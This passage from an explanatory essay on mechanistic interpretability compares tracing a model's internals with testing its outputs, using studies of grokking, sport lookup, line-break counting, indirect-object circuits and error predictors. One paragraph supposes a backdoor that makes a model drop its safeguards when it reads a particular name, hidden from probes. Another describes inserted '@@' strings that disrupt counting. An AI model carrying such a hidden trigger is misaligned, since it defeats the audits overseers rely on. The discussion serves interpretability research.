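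Their study also corrected the earlier account of the Pizza networks. Overall, the outputs fitted the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula (98% of the variation against 86%). The neurons also carry a weaker second frequency, twice the first, which adds to the correct answer's score where the Pizza algorithm is weakest. Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles of this kind in their own network but judged that they played no significant part in its predictions. Yip and colleagues retrained the network to obtain 151 versions, and in only 100 of them did all the neurons have matching input and output frequencies, as the new explanation requires.

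### Rival accounts of permutation networks

Other researchers have carefully traced networks that combine permutations, and have disagreed about the basic algorithm. A permutation is a way of rearranging a set of objects, and five objects have 120 of them. Carrying out one permutation and then another is always equivalent to carrying out a single permutation, which the network has to output.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the Clock account to this task. It proposed that the network represents each permutation by a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and looks for the permutation whose matrix fits the product. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues then reported that they had completely reverse-engineered networks trained on permutations of five and six objects, and had found a different algorithm. They concluded that the networks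 sort permutations into classes called cosets, for example by where each permutation sends object 1. If the first permutation moves object 1 to place 3, and the second moves whatever is in place 3 to place 5, the combination moves object 1 to place 5. A network that combines enough facts like this can identify the answer without multiplying matrices.

Both accounts give the correct answer for every pair, so no accuracy test can decide between them, which makes this a case of non-identifiability. Stander and colleagues present the disagreement as a warning about the current state of interpretability research, because the earlier team had also supported its account with evidence from inside the network. One way to compare the accounts is to use compact proofs to turn each into a guarantee, then favor the account with the better guarantee. Wu and colleagues took up the dispute in 2024, and *Evaluating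 Explanations* (2025) lists their paper among those that use compact proofs.

### Testing every input instead

Almost none of this work was needed to predict the networks' answers, because a computer can run every possible input and store the results in a table. The modular addition networks have only 12,769 and 3,481 possible inputs. For the permutations of five objects, *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) notes that training on 40% of the pairs leaves 8,640 to test, all of them new combinations of familiar permutations. Even the lists of four numbers are few enough to run in full, and Gross and colleagues chose a length of four for that reason.

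Tracers can reasonably reply that they picked such tasks because exhaustive testing lets them check their explanations. But this makes success on these tasks evidence about how well tracing works, not an example of using it to predict untested behavior. Where exhaustive testing is impractical or impossible, the traces are also less complete. No one could test the curve detectors on every possible image, and the evidence that the reconstruction matches them comes from synthetic curves. Five-digit addition has 10 billion questions, and Quirke and Barez say they have not worked out how the network computes the first two digits of its answer.

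As lists get longer, the computation needed to test every list grows much faster than the computation needed for a good proof. Going from four numbers to ten raises the number of possible lists from 17 million to about 10<sup>18</sup>, too many to run. By the formula Gross and colleagues give, the work of checking simplified lists rises only about sixfold. They confirmed that their technique also works on 604 further networks trained on lists of other lengths. For longer lists, a guarantee could provide information that testing cannot, provided the guaranteed accuracy stays high. In networks with more layers, whether it stays high depends on whether someone can explain why the small errors cancel.

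## Tracing early layers in language models

Unlike the networks in the last section, which each did one small task, a language model does many tasks with the same weights. Its early layers must turn pieces of words into a form that later layers can use. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind tried to trace one such step and came to doubt that this kind of tracing is necessary.

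### Looking up an athlete's sport

The team wanted to know how a model retrieves memorised facts. Most earlier traces had covered behaviours that depend on a handful of components, but models seem to store more facts than they have neurons, so superposition is hard to avoid. The team studied Pythia 2.8B, a publicly available model with 2.8 billion parameters, and a single type of fact: whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football.

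Each prompt gave one completed example, about Tiger Woods and golf, followed by a line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The researchers started with several thousand athletes and kept the 1,500 for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. If the model picked a sport at random for athletes it had never learnt, it would be right about a third of the time. The 50% threshold was meant to exclude most of these lucky guesses, but Google DeepMind acknowledges that some probably got through.

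The researchers then removed whatever the task did not need. For names of two tokens, the remaining circuit works in three steps (layers are numbered from 0):

1. Attention heads in layers 0 and 1 copy the first name to the surname's position. The result is roughly the sum of two lists of numbers, one for each name.
2. MLP layers 2 to 6, which have about 50,000 neurons between them, turn this sum into a representation of the person. The sport now lies along fixed directions.
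3. A head in layer 16 carries the sport to the end of the prompt and raises the probability of the right word.

The team could explain the first and last steps well. They built a probe for the sport from the weights of the layer-16 head and the output layer, without training it on any examples. Each row of the table adds a simplification to those above it and gives the resulting accuracy.

| Simplification | Accuracy |
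|---|---|
| None (the filter guarantees this score) | 100% |
| Replace the later layers with the probe | 98% |
| Read the sport after layer 6 instead of layer 16 | about 90% |
| Remove the text before the name, and all attention from layer 2 onwards | 85% |
| Overwrite MLP layer 1 with its average output | 81% |

On two-token names alone, the fully reduced circuit scored 86%. The circuit identifies the sport even when nothing before the name mentions sport, so the model apparently retrieves the fact whenever it processes the name.

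### How might five layers store the facts?

The team had set out to explain the middle step. The simplest way to recognise a full name is with a neuron that acts as an AND gate. If "is Michael" and "is Jordan" are each 1 when true and 0 when false, relu(is Michael + is Jordan − 1) is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. One neuron per athlete would be wasteful, so the team first hypothesised that many neurons each do this for several athletes, working directly from the name.

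Google DeepMind reports that three predictions of this hypothesis failed. One was that the five layers work in parallel, but cutting the connections between them reduced performance, especially when those connections came from layer 2. Another was that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person, because the model has to recognise the same name each time. But across nine facts about Michael Jordan, including his draft year and shirt number, a neuron's importance for one fact barely predicted its importance for another.

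The third prediction was that the neurons feeding the probe would compute the AND themselves. To test this, the researchers took a neuron's average activation on Michael Jordan, subtracted its averages on other Jordans and on other Michaels, and added back its average on unrelated names. The result is 1 for a perfect AND gate (1 − 0 − 0 + 0) and 0 for a neuron that only adds the two names. In the median case, the neuron itself produced only about 23% of this result. The rest was already present in its input, so earlier layers had computed part of the AND.

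The team called its other hypothesis "hash and lookup". A neuron that works directly from the sum of two names has an awkward limitation. Suppose it gives each name a score and fires when the total exceeds T. To fire for the basketball players Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, it needs

m + j > T and t + d > T.

Adding these gives (m + d) + (t + j) > 2T, so the neuron must also fire for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, or both. The model could avoid this if its first few MLP layers scrambled each full name into a pattern unlike that of any other name, as a hash function does. Later layers could then look up the sport from that pattern.

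The early layers did more than scramble their input. Scrambling alone would add no information about sport and would treat famous and made-up names alike. When the researchers trained a probe after each layer and tested it on new names, its accuracy rose fairly smoothly throughout, with a marked jump between layers 4 and 5. The MLP layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown combinations of the same first names and surnames.

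The layers do some scrambling. If a layer preserved the sum, its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would add up to the same total as its outputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Most MLP layers went 60% to 70% of the way towards destroying this relationship. This left open a weaker version of the hypothesis, that the layers scramble names and look up sports at the same time, but the team found it extremely hard to test because it rules out so little.

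The researchers did find one neuron in layer 5 that responded more to baseball players than to other athletes, with an AUC of 0.89. Replacing its activation with its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But on ordinary text, the neuron also responded to cricket, to the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External Links", and to "goal" in "goalkeeping". A label based only on the 1,500 athletes would have been wrong about much of what activates it. The team stopped after six or seven person-months without explaining how the weights store the facts.

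### The case for leaving the lookup closed

The Google DeepMind researchers argue that the meaningful intermediate results they were looking for may not exist. They point out that knowing LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help anyone work out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. A trace explains a computation through intermediate results such as a carry in addition, which exist when many inputs share a property that bears on the answer. Many athletes share the first name George, but knowing that name barely helps predict their sport. In pure memorisation, no available property is more useful for predicting the answer.

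A neuron in such a network can still be described exactly, but only by listing its outputs: 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge, and so on. Adding up the lists for all the neurons gives a table of names and sports, which anyone could get by running the names through the network. On this view, the weights are one of many possible solutions to a large set of constraints, and a complete trace would add little to the table.

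The known names also form a finite set, so the table can be complete. Researchers already treat a model's embedding this way, studying what its lists of numbers represent without asking how training produced them. The team recommends treating the early MLP layers as a similar table for names that span several tokens, and studying how later layers use what it returns. The team also trained small networks to memorise arbitrary labels for pairs of integers. These were no easier to interpret, so the difficulty wasn't specific to Pythia.

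Few real tasks are pure memorisation, though. To form English plurals, one can usually add "s" but must memorise exceptions such as "children". The team calls this memorisation with rules of thumb and accepts that tracing could find the rules. The sports task also has some rules of thumb, since some surnames alone give a clue and a name's cultural origin may too. The model's accuracy was much higher than such clues could explain, so the team thinks it relies mostly on memorisation for this task.

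The idea of a table indexed by names also depends on the assumption that early layers ignore the rest of the text. In a separate test, Google DeepMind cut passages down to their last few tokens and measured how much the final token's stream changed. With five tokens left, the stream in early layers was similar to the original but not identical, and the similarity declined gradually up to about layer 10. Punctuation and common words depended more on distant text than word fragments did. The assumption is therefore a fair approximation for names but a worse one for other tokens.

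### What the table implies for unfamiliar names

The project's only direct observation about unfamiliar names is that the MLP layers produce smaller outputs for them. The following analysis of the closed-table view is not an experimental result.

Suppose the model has learned of no athlete named "Tim Jordan". A table of known athletes has no entry for him, but the five layers still produce an output, and a probe that must choose between three sports will return one of them. The table can't be used to predict which one. The reduced circuit also leaves out MLP layer 1 because it hardly affects which sport the model retrieves. The researchers suspect that this layer helps later heads detect whether a name belongs to an athlete at all. If they are right, the simplification removed a layer that matters a good deal for people other than the athletes in the study.

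We can fix the table by running "Tim Jordan" through the model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token names, and running them all through the five layers would take about 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations, or some hours on a modern graphics processor. We can therefore complete the table for two-token names without knowing how the weights produce it. But there are 125 trillion possible three-token names, and each further token multiplies the number by 50,000.

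The team worked out the simple sum only for two-token names, but a misspelling such as "Micheal Jordan" may be split into three or four tokens. The table for correct spellings therefore doesn't show whether the model will still connect the name with basketball. A tester could easily try common misspellings of a name, and would probably learn the answer long before anyone traced it.

Facts that nobody has thought to probe for are harder to find. A probe for sport detects only sport, though the same layers also retrieve Michael Jordan's college and one of his films. If someone had trained a model to drop its safeguards whenever it reads a particular name, running that name through the early layers would activate the association, but an analyst probing only for sport wouldn't notice it.

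The researchers raise a version of this problem when they note that, without understanding the mechanism, it may be hard to verify that one has found every fact the layers supply. They suggest measuring how much of the model's performance on representative text the known facts account for. This would reveal a missing category of common facts, but a single association with an obscure name would hardly affect the measurement, because representative text would rarely contain the name. A complete trace might expose the association, but six or seven person-months of tracing did not explain how the layers supply facts about even three sports.

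### A string that disrupts character counting

Early layers also do work that follows a rule. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, which is common in old emails and court rulings. To predict where a line ends, the model must track how many characters the line already contains, but its input tokens are arbitrary numbers that don't indicate their length.

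In one test text, each line is limited to 50 characters and the last line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", would bring it to 51 with the space, so the model should start a new line. In another version the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to 46.

Most of the counting happens in the attention heads of the first two layers. At the start of a line, a head attends to the previous line break. After a certain number of tokens, s, it begins to spread its attention over recent tokens instead, up to r of them. Because a token averages about four characters, full attention to the line break corresponds to an estimate of about 4s characters, and no attention to it corresponds to about 4(s + r). With illustrative values of 8 for both s and r, the estimates would be 32 and 64. The head then adjusts its estimate if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.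 Together, heads with different values of s and r give a finer estimate, and probes after layer 1 recover the count with a typical error of five characters.

Other heads compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. To check that the model uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the count's value in the aluminium text with values typical of other positions. This changed whether the model broke the line.

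If the count depends on attention to the previous line break, an input that draws attention elsewhere should disrupt it. Gurnee and colleagues examined the same heads on a wider range of text and found that, in files that record changes to program code, the heads sometimes attended to the marker "@@", after which a new count may sensibly begin. They therefore inserted "@@" into the aluminium text without changing the line's length. As they had predicted, the heads attended to the marker, and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break.

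They also inserted 180 different pairs of characters at the same positions. Most pairs lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79, and the line break usually remained the top prediction. A few pairs lowered it much more, and most of those are also common in code. Pairs that drew more attention away from the line break tended to lower its probability more, which supports the explanation.

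This is a forecast about an unfamiliar input, derived from early layers. But the researchers did not derive "@@" from the weights alone; they found it by watching the heads on more varied text. They found the other disruptive pairs by trying them, and someone who tried a similar list without tracing the early layers would have found them too. The trace did give them a reason to insert stray symbols into a paragraph about chemistry, which few testers would think of doing.

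Gurnee and colleagues also did not establish whether the model takes the line width from the longest earlier line or from an average of recent ones, so the trace is not enough to predict its behavior on some other unfamiliar inputs. If a text changes from 80-character lines to 50-character lines halfway through, the two possibilities imply different line breaks, and we would have to run the model to see which it produces.

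The trace was also hard to obtain. The team first tried probes and interventions without a learned dictionary of features, and made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. With the dictionary, they found dozens of features vaguely related to line breaks, but the features' roles became clear only when the team used artificial texts with controlled widths. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on publicly available models, likewise reports that automatically generated labels often miss what such features do in counting.

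### A circuit that works where its algorithm fails

One of the best-known circuits in a language model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Researchers traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small and described it as an algorithm: find all the names, discard any that appear more than once, and output the one that remains.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) used that description to design prompts on which the algorithm should fail. In one version, they inserted "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. Both names then appear twice, so the algorithm discards both. In another, they also inserted a sentence in which Mary sits on a bench. If the circuit suppresses the name repeated most often, it should answer "John" here.

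The researchers tested the whole model and the circuit alone. To isolate the circuit, they overwrote everything outside it with average values. The percentages below are the approximate preference for "Mary" over "John", converted from their average differences in log probability.

| Prompt | Answer implied by the algorithm | Circuit alone | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary named once | Mary | 96% | 97% |
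| Mary named twice | No clear answer | 94% | 89% |
| Mary named three times | John | 96% | 77% |

The verbal description therefore underestimated how well the model would perform on the new sentences, while the isolated circuit overestimated it. Tests on the original sentences alone would have given no reason to doubt either one.

The isolated circuit did well because researchers test a circuit by overwriting the rest of the model. The original sentences repeat only John's name, so the earlier team had included the connections that detect a second "John" but none that detect a second "Mary". When Nainani and colleagues overwrote everything else, the circuit could detect only the repeated "John", and it suppressed "John" every time. In the whole model, some heads respond to both repetitions, which makes the model less certain.

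Tracing the model again on the new prompts gave a better account. The model used the same 26 components, with 10 extra connections when Mary appeared twice and 20 when she appeared three times. These larger circuits favoured "Mary" less strongly than the original circuit did, and their behaviour was closer to the whole model's. Nainani and colleagues also found that the model did better when Mary was named before John, and identified a head in layer 2 that tends to favour whichever name comes first. That head probably helps determine which repeated name the model suppresses, but they found it only after seeing the results.

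The list of components therefore carried over to the new prompts much better than the description of what they compute. The old trace was still useful to a tester, because the algorithm it described relied on an assumption the tester could deliberately break, but it was a poor basis for predicting what would happen then.

### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

The addition network traced by Quirke and Barez used one method for every sum, so one gap in it accounted for a whole class of errors. Large language models seem to do arithmetic less systematically. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models with between about 6 billion and 70 billion parameters, using short questions such as "226 − 68 =". Their main example was Llama 3 8B, which reads every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token.

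In that model, the first MLP layer processes the numbers and the operator, a few attention heads copy the results to the final position, and MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. For each operation, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For example, one is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of numbers in that range.

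Several neurons of this kind can together identify the answer, though none can alone. Suppose, with invented scores, that one neuron adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number from 140 to 160, and a third to every number ending in 8. The right answer, 158, gets three points, while 148, 155 and 168 get only two each. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. They were able to assign 91% of the important neurons to at least one pattern.

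The researchers predicted that disabling the neurons for one pattern would reduce accuracy more on questions that fit the pattern than on other questions. It did, and accuracy on the fitting questions fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. They also used the numbers in each question to identify the neurons that should matter for it. Disabling those neurons reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons associated with other patterns. The account therefore predicts how disabling neurons affects accuracy on individual questions.

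It was much worse at predicting which questions the intact model gets wrong. Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations for the errors. If the model lacked enough heuristics for some questions, the questions it got wrong should have had fewer relevant neurons, but on average they had more. If the relevant neurons gave the right answer too little support, total support for the right answer should have been lower on the questions the model got wrong. In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, it was only slightly lower.

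Part of the difficulty is that the labels describe the neurons only approximately. A neuron that responds to most questions with an even first number may stay inactive for 226 − 68, even though 226 is even. A forecast based on the label "first number is even" would wrongly include that neuron's contribution. The researchers also warn that a model that reads numbers one digit at a time might work differently, so a trace of Llama 3 8B may not apply to a model that splits text differently.

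Because the model uses so many partial rules, a rule inferred from some sums may mislead on others. But this isn't a strong reason to trace the early layers, because the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues examined are in the middle and late layers, and the team described them without explaining how the first MLP layer processes the numbers.

### Making the weights easier to trace

In 2025, researchers tried two ways to reduce the labour of tracing. One was to split a trained network's weights into simpler parts rather than relying on the activations alone. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) write the weights as a sum of components. They adjust the components, aiming for them to add up to the original weights, for each input to need as few of them as possible, and for each component to be simple.

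The requirement that the components add up to the whole network is attractive for studying unfamiliar inputs. The extra neuron in the earlier network g was always off on familiar inputs, so an SAE trained on those activations could not learn anything about it. A decomposition of the weights has to include the neuron's weights in at least one component. Familiar data still wouldn't show what those weights do or which other weights belong with them, so an analyst would have to work that out from the weights themselves.

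Braun and colleagues demonstrated the method on toy networks, where they could compare the components with mechanisms they already knew. The method took a lot of compute to run and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey made it more stable in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) and applied it to somewhat larger toy networks. These networks are still far smaller than the part of Pythia that looks up sports.

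The other approach is to train a network that is easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. One of their circuits closes quoted text with the matching quotation mark. An early MLP layer contains one neuron that detects quotation marks and another that distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text.

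That trace runs from the early layers to the output, which the sports project never achieved, but it explains a simpler behaviour in a network designed for tracing. Making the weights sparser also makes a network of a given size less capable. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters, and even Pythia 2.8B has roughly a hundred times as many. They reported only preliminary results on using sparse networks to explain ordinary ones.

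### Whether to keep trying

The Google DeepMind team regarded its failure as evidence against trying to trace everything in a model, but not against tracing in general. In 2023 it still hoped to trace as much as possible, studying the crucial parts closely and leaving others untraced. Under its later pragmatic programme, the sports lookup needs no further work because a probe can already identify the sport.

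Gao defends the ambitious aim because several explanations can fit the same behaviour, as the sentences about John and Mary illustrate. The verbal algorithm and the isolated circuit both gave the right answer on the original prompts but made poor predictions on the new ones. A more complete trace came much closer to the model's actual behaviour. But the researchers knew the model's output about Mary as soon as they ran the prompts, and had to trace the circuit again to explain it.

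If early MLP layers hold only facts like an athlete's sport, we lose little by leaving them unexplained, since we can look up any name that interests us. If they also hold rare associations that change how the model behaves, we would need to know which names to look up. The team said in 2023 that it would welcome concrete cases where a practical task requires understanding such tangled computation. Character counting is not quite such a case. Its attention heads affected the count about four times as much as the MLP layers did, so Gurnee and colleagues set aside the MLP layers, where the sports project got stuck.

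## Direct comparisons of the methods

Most studies of prediction test one method at a time, so they can't show whether another method would have done better on the same question. A few research groups have built some predictors from a model's outputs and others from its internals, then scored both kinds on the same task.

Direct comparisons of these methods are easy to bias. Lee and colleagues ask that claims about a model's internals be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, but a claim could meet all three standards and still predict no better than a test that takes little work. A fair comparison should therefore also give both sides similar amounts of labour and computing, and the rival method should be the strongest available. If one side starts out knowing how the model does the task, the work that produced this knowledge should count towards that side's total. The researchers should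 also choose the unfamiliar inputs before they see which method does well on them.

### Predicting which answers are wrong

The fullest comparison for language models comes from Huang and colleagues, who asked whether one can tell right answers from wrong ones without knowing the right answer. They mainly studied Llama 3 8B Instruct, on five tasks:

- Price range: say whether an item's price lies between two given amounts.
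- Repeated name: read a sentence that mentions two people and then one of them again, and name the other. This is the John and Mary task.
- City and country: complete a record with the country in which a city lies.
- Multiple choice: answer questions from MMLU.
- Harry Potter: obey an instruction to reveal nothing about the books when asked which book a passage comes from.

For each task, the researchers built their predictors on one kind of prompt and wrote two altered kinds, called "unfamiliar" here, that left the task unchanged. In one task, they replaced the dollar sign with "£" or added typos. In another, they used the names of ancient Chinese poets or reworded the question about the names. In the city records, they put the labels into Japanese or drew all the example cities from one country. In MMLU, they renamed options A to D "Alfa" to "Delta" or added a fifth option reading "The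 correct answer is A". They lengthened the Harry Potter passages or reworded the question about them.

The study compared three families of predictor. The simplest is the model's confidence, the probability it gives to the words of its own answer. The second is a probe trained on right and wrong answers. Its position, such as the last token of the prompt, is chosen without knowledge of how the model does the task. The third uses causal variables that earlier research had identified. The researchers tuned all the predictors on familiar prompts only, which is a strength of the study.

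They scored the predictors by AUC-ROC (called AUC in earlier tables), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3. Of the six pairs, only one is in the wrong order (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so even with a high-AUC predictor, users can't tell from the scores alone how many answers are wrong, and they still have to choose the score below which to distrust the model.

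### Copying a value from one prompt into another

To use a causal variable, one must first find it. According to earlier research on the price task, the model makes two checks. Call them P (is the price above the lower amount?) and Q (is it below the upper amount?). The model answers "yes" if both are true. An *interchange intervention* tests whether a certain part of the activations holds P:

1. Run the model on a base prompt, such as an item at $7 and a range of $5 to $10. P and Q are both true, and the model answers "yes".
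2. Run it on a source prompt with the same range and an item at $3. Now P is false, Q is true, and the answer is "no".
3. Run the base prompt again, but overwrite the part that supposedly holds P with its value from the source prompt. Leave everything else alone.
4. Compare the new answer with the algorithm's. With P false and Q true, it should be "no".

If the researchers copy the part that holds Q instead, the answer should stay "yes", because Q is true in both prompts.

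For example, suppose the activations are (3, 5) for the base prompt and (−1, 2) for the source prompt, and the first number holds P. Overwriting P with its source value gives (−1, 5). In a real model the variable usually lies along directions that mix many neurons, so Huang and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a training procedure that adjusts the directions until the interventions produce the algorithm's answers as often as possible. They trained it on 10,000 pairs of prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly.

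*Counterfactual simulation* turns this into a forecast. Suppose the model says "yes" to an item at £7 and a range of £5 to £10, and we want to know whether to believe it:

1. Record the values at the locations of P and Q on the new prompt.
2. Take a familiar prompt that the model answered correctly and in which only P is false, such as $3 with a range of $5 to $10. The answer there is "no".
3. Insert the new prompt's value of P. If the model found P to be true for the new prompt, the "no" should turn into "yes".
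4. Do the same for Q, with a familiar prompt in which only Q is false, such as an item at $12.
5. Repeat with many familiar prompts. The score is the share of insertions that give the answer the algorithm implies.

A high score suggests that the model reached its answer in the way that has worked on familiar prompts, while a low score suggests that it said "yes" for some other reason. A "no" is harder to handle because it doesn't reveal which check failed, so the researchers had to infer the values of P and Q from the effects of the insertions. They also noticed that the model apparently takes a shortcut when P is false and may say "no" without checking Q.

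### How the predictors did

The table gives the AUC of one predictor from each family. The confidence figures use the first few words of the answer.

| Task and prompts | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, familiar | 96% | 0.793 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Price range, "£" for "$" | 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Price range, typos | 80% | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.875 |
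| Repeated name, familiar | 98% | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Repeated name, Chinese names | 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Repeated name, reworded | 71% | 0.650 | 0.444 | 0.815 |
| City and country, familiar | 90% | 0.796 | 0.895 | 0.908 |
| City and country, Japanese labels | 86% | 0.874 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| City and country, examples from one country | 78% | 0.693 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, familiar | 65% | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
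| MMLU, renamed options | 60% | 0.707 | 0.784 | 0.765 |
| MMLU, misleading fifth option | 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, familiar | 97% | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.919 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 96% | 0.626 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter, reworded | 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

On familiar prompts, the probe at the last token was nearly as good as the simulation, averaging 0.88 against 0.90. On the altered prompts, the probe's average fell to 0.71, while the simulation's fell only to 0.86. The difference was clearest in the price task, where the probe did better than the simulation on dollar prices but little better than guessing when the currency symbol changed. Someone who had tested only dollar prices would have trusted the probe more.

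Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods on unfamiliar prompts. In the published scores, the simulation has an average AUC of 0.862. The best single earlier method, confidence in the first few words, averages 0.723, so the gain is about 0.14. Using the best simple predictor for each kind of altered prompt, instead of one method throughout, would raise the 0.723 to about 0.80 and cut the gain to about 0.06, but no one could pick that well in advance. For example, confidence measured only on the words that give the answer scored 0.931 on the longer Harry Potter passages, well above the simulation, but 0.491 on the reworded question, slightly worse than chance.

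Moving the ordinary probe from the last token to the location of the causal variable raised its average on altered prompts from 0.71 to 0.78, which accounts for part of the gain. The insertions account for the rest. *Value probing*, a method that needs less computation, trains a classifier to tell the variable's possible values apart and treats an unclear value as a sign of error. It averaged 0.75 and scored only 0.60 on familiar city records.

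The causal methods did best where researchers knew the model's algorithm. MMLU questions range from abstract algebra to international law, and researchers knew only how the model picks one of the listed options. On MMLU, the simulation predicted worse than the model's confidence on familiar questions, and worse than the probe when the options had new names.

### Was it a fair contest?

The simulation benefited from earlier work that the table does not show. Other researchers had already worked out the algorithms and checked them, which isn't necessary when predicting from confidence.

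The simulation also uses more computing, because every new prompt requires another run of the model for each familiar prompt that receives its values. Huang and colleagues therefore left it out of their test of a 70-billion-parameter model. With the same number of runs, an active tester could try methods that the study didn't compare, such as changing "£" back to "$" to see whether the answer stayed the same, or asking the question in 20 different wordings and counting the disagreements. Reading confidence off a single run involves no such tests, so the results don't show that a model's internals predict its behavior better than active testing does.

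The choice of altered prompts may also have helped the simulation, because the researchers deliberately picked changes that noticeably lowered the model's accuracy. This is reasonable, since harmless changes rarely need a warning. In a supplementary test, they drew the example cities from seven different countries in turn. With Vietnamese cities, the model's accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and the best version of confidence matched the simulation (0.933 against 0.932). With cities in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%, the best version of confidence scored 0.739, and the simulation stayed at 0.931. The main comparison uses the Suriname scores, although it gives the accuracy as 78%. So the simulation's advantage in that row is real, but it is the largest of the seven or close to it.

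None of this accounts for the simulation's lead over the probe on the price and name tasks, which was often very large. Those tasks also have the best-understood algorithms. Here, the quantities that cause the answer were usually the better predictors, whereas in the bracket networks of Li and colleagues, the attention heads that predicted the rule could work against it.

### What the simulation leaves untraced

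Huang and colleagues did not trace how Llama 3 8B computes P and Q. The model has 32 layers, and the variables for the five tasks lie between layers 8 and 18. In the simulation, they took the value there and checked what the later layers did with it. They treated everything from the raw tokens to that point as a black box, much as the Google DeepMind team recommended for the lookup of athletes' sports.

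This limits the kinds of error it can catch. Suppose the early layers encode "£7" as a smaller number and store a clear "false" for P, so the model answers "no". When the researchers insert that value into familiar prompts, the model answers "no" there too, as the algorithm implies. The score is therefore high even though the original answer was wrong. The simulation detects missing or garbled values, but not a wrong value that looks like any other. The high scores on most tasks suggest that Llama's errors on these prompts seldom take this form, but another model or another change in the prompts might produce more of them.

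The study suggests that also checking variables from earlier in the computation would help little. Some representations in earlier layers passed the interchange test very well but were weak predictors of whether the model would answer an unfamiliar prompt correctly. The researchers think this is probably because the model computes these easy intermediate results whether or not it goes on to make a mistake. For example, a hypothetical model might detect the repeated name in every sentence it reads and still choose the wrong name half the time. Confirming that it detected the repetition wouldn't help predict which answers were right. Higher interchange scores went with better predictions up to a point, but once the scores were nearly perfect, raising them further didn't improve the predictions.

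### Ranking image models by their circuits

*Inside-Out* (2026) compares internal and external predictors of vision transformers' average accuracy. It automatically extracts a circuit, here a map of the causal interactions between a network's internal representations, and reduces it to a number without anyone having to interpret the circuit.

The paper proposes two such numbers. Dependency Depth Bias is used before deployment to predict which of several models will do best on a set of unlabelled new images. Circuit Shift Score is used after deployment to detect whether a model's accuracy is falling as the images change. The two numbers tracked actual performance better than existing measures, including the model's confidence and accuracy on the line, by an average of 11.0% and 45.3% respectively.

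In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, a second team (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) later compared both measures with a longer list of rivals. They trained 48 image classifiers, combining four designs, four training objectives and three ways of discouraging overfitting. Each dataset contains several styles of image, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The researchers trained the networks on all the styles but one, then tested them on the style left out.

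Their own measure, the Circuit Alignment Score, needs no images in the new style. For each class and each familiar style, an automatic procedure finds the circuit, the sparse set of neurons and connections that produces the prediction. The score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class in different styles, minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the circuits for photographed and painted dogs have a similarity of 0.8, and those for photographed and painted horses 0.7. The similarity is 0.3 between the circuits for photographed dogs and painted horses, and 0.4 between those for photographed horses and painted dogs. The score is 0.75 − 0.35 = 0.40. It would fall if the circuits for photographed and painted dogs became less similar, or if the circuits for dogs and horses became more similar.

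The table shows the rank correlation between each predictor and accuracy on the new style, where 1 means the predictor puts the networks in exactly the right order.

| Predictor | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the outputs on new images | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Agreement between networks | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy on familiar images | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
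| Dependency Depth Bias (vision transformers only) | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Circuit Shift Score (vision transformers only) | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Circuit Alignment Score | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

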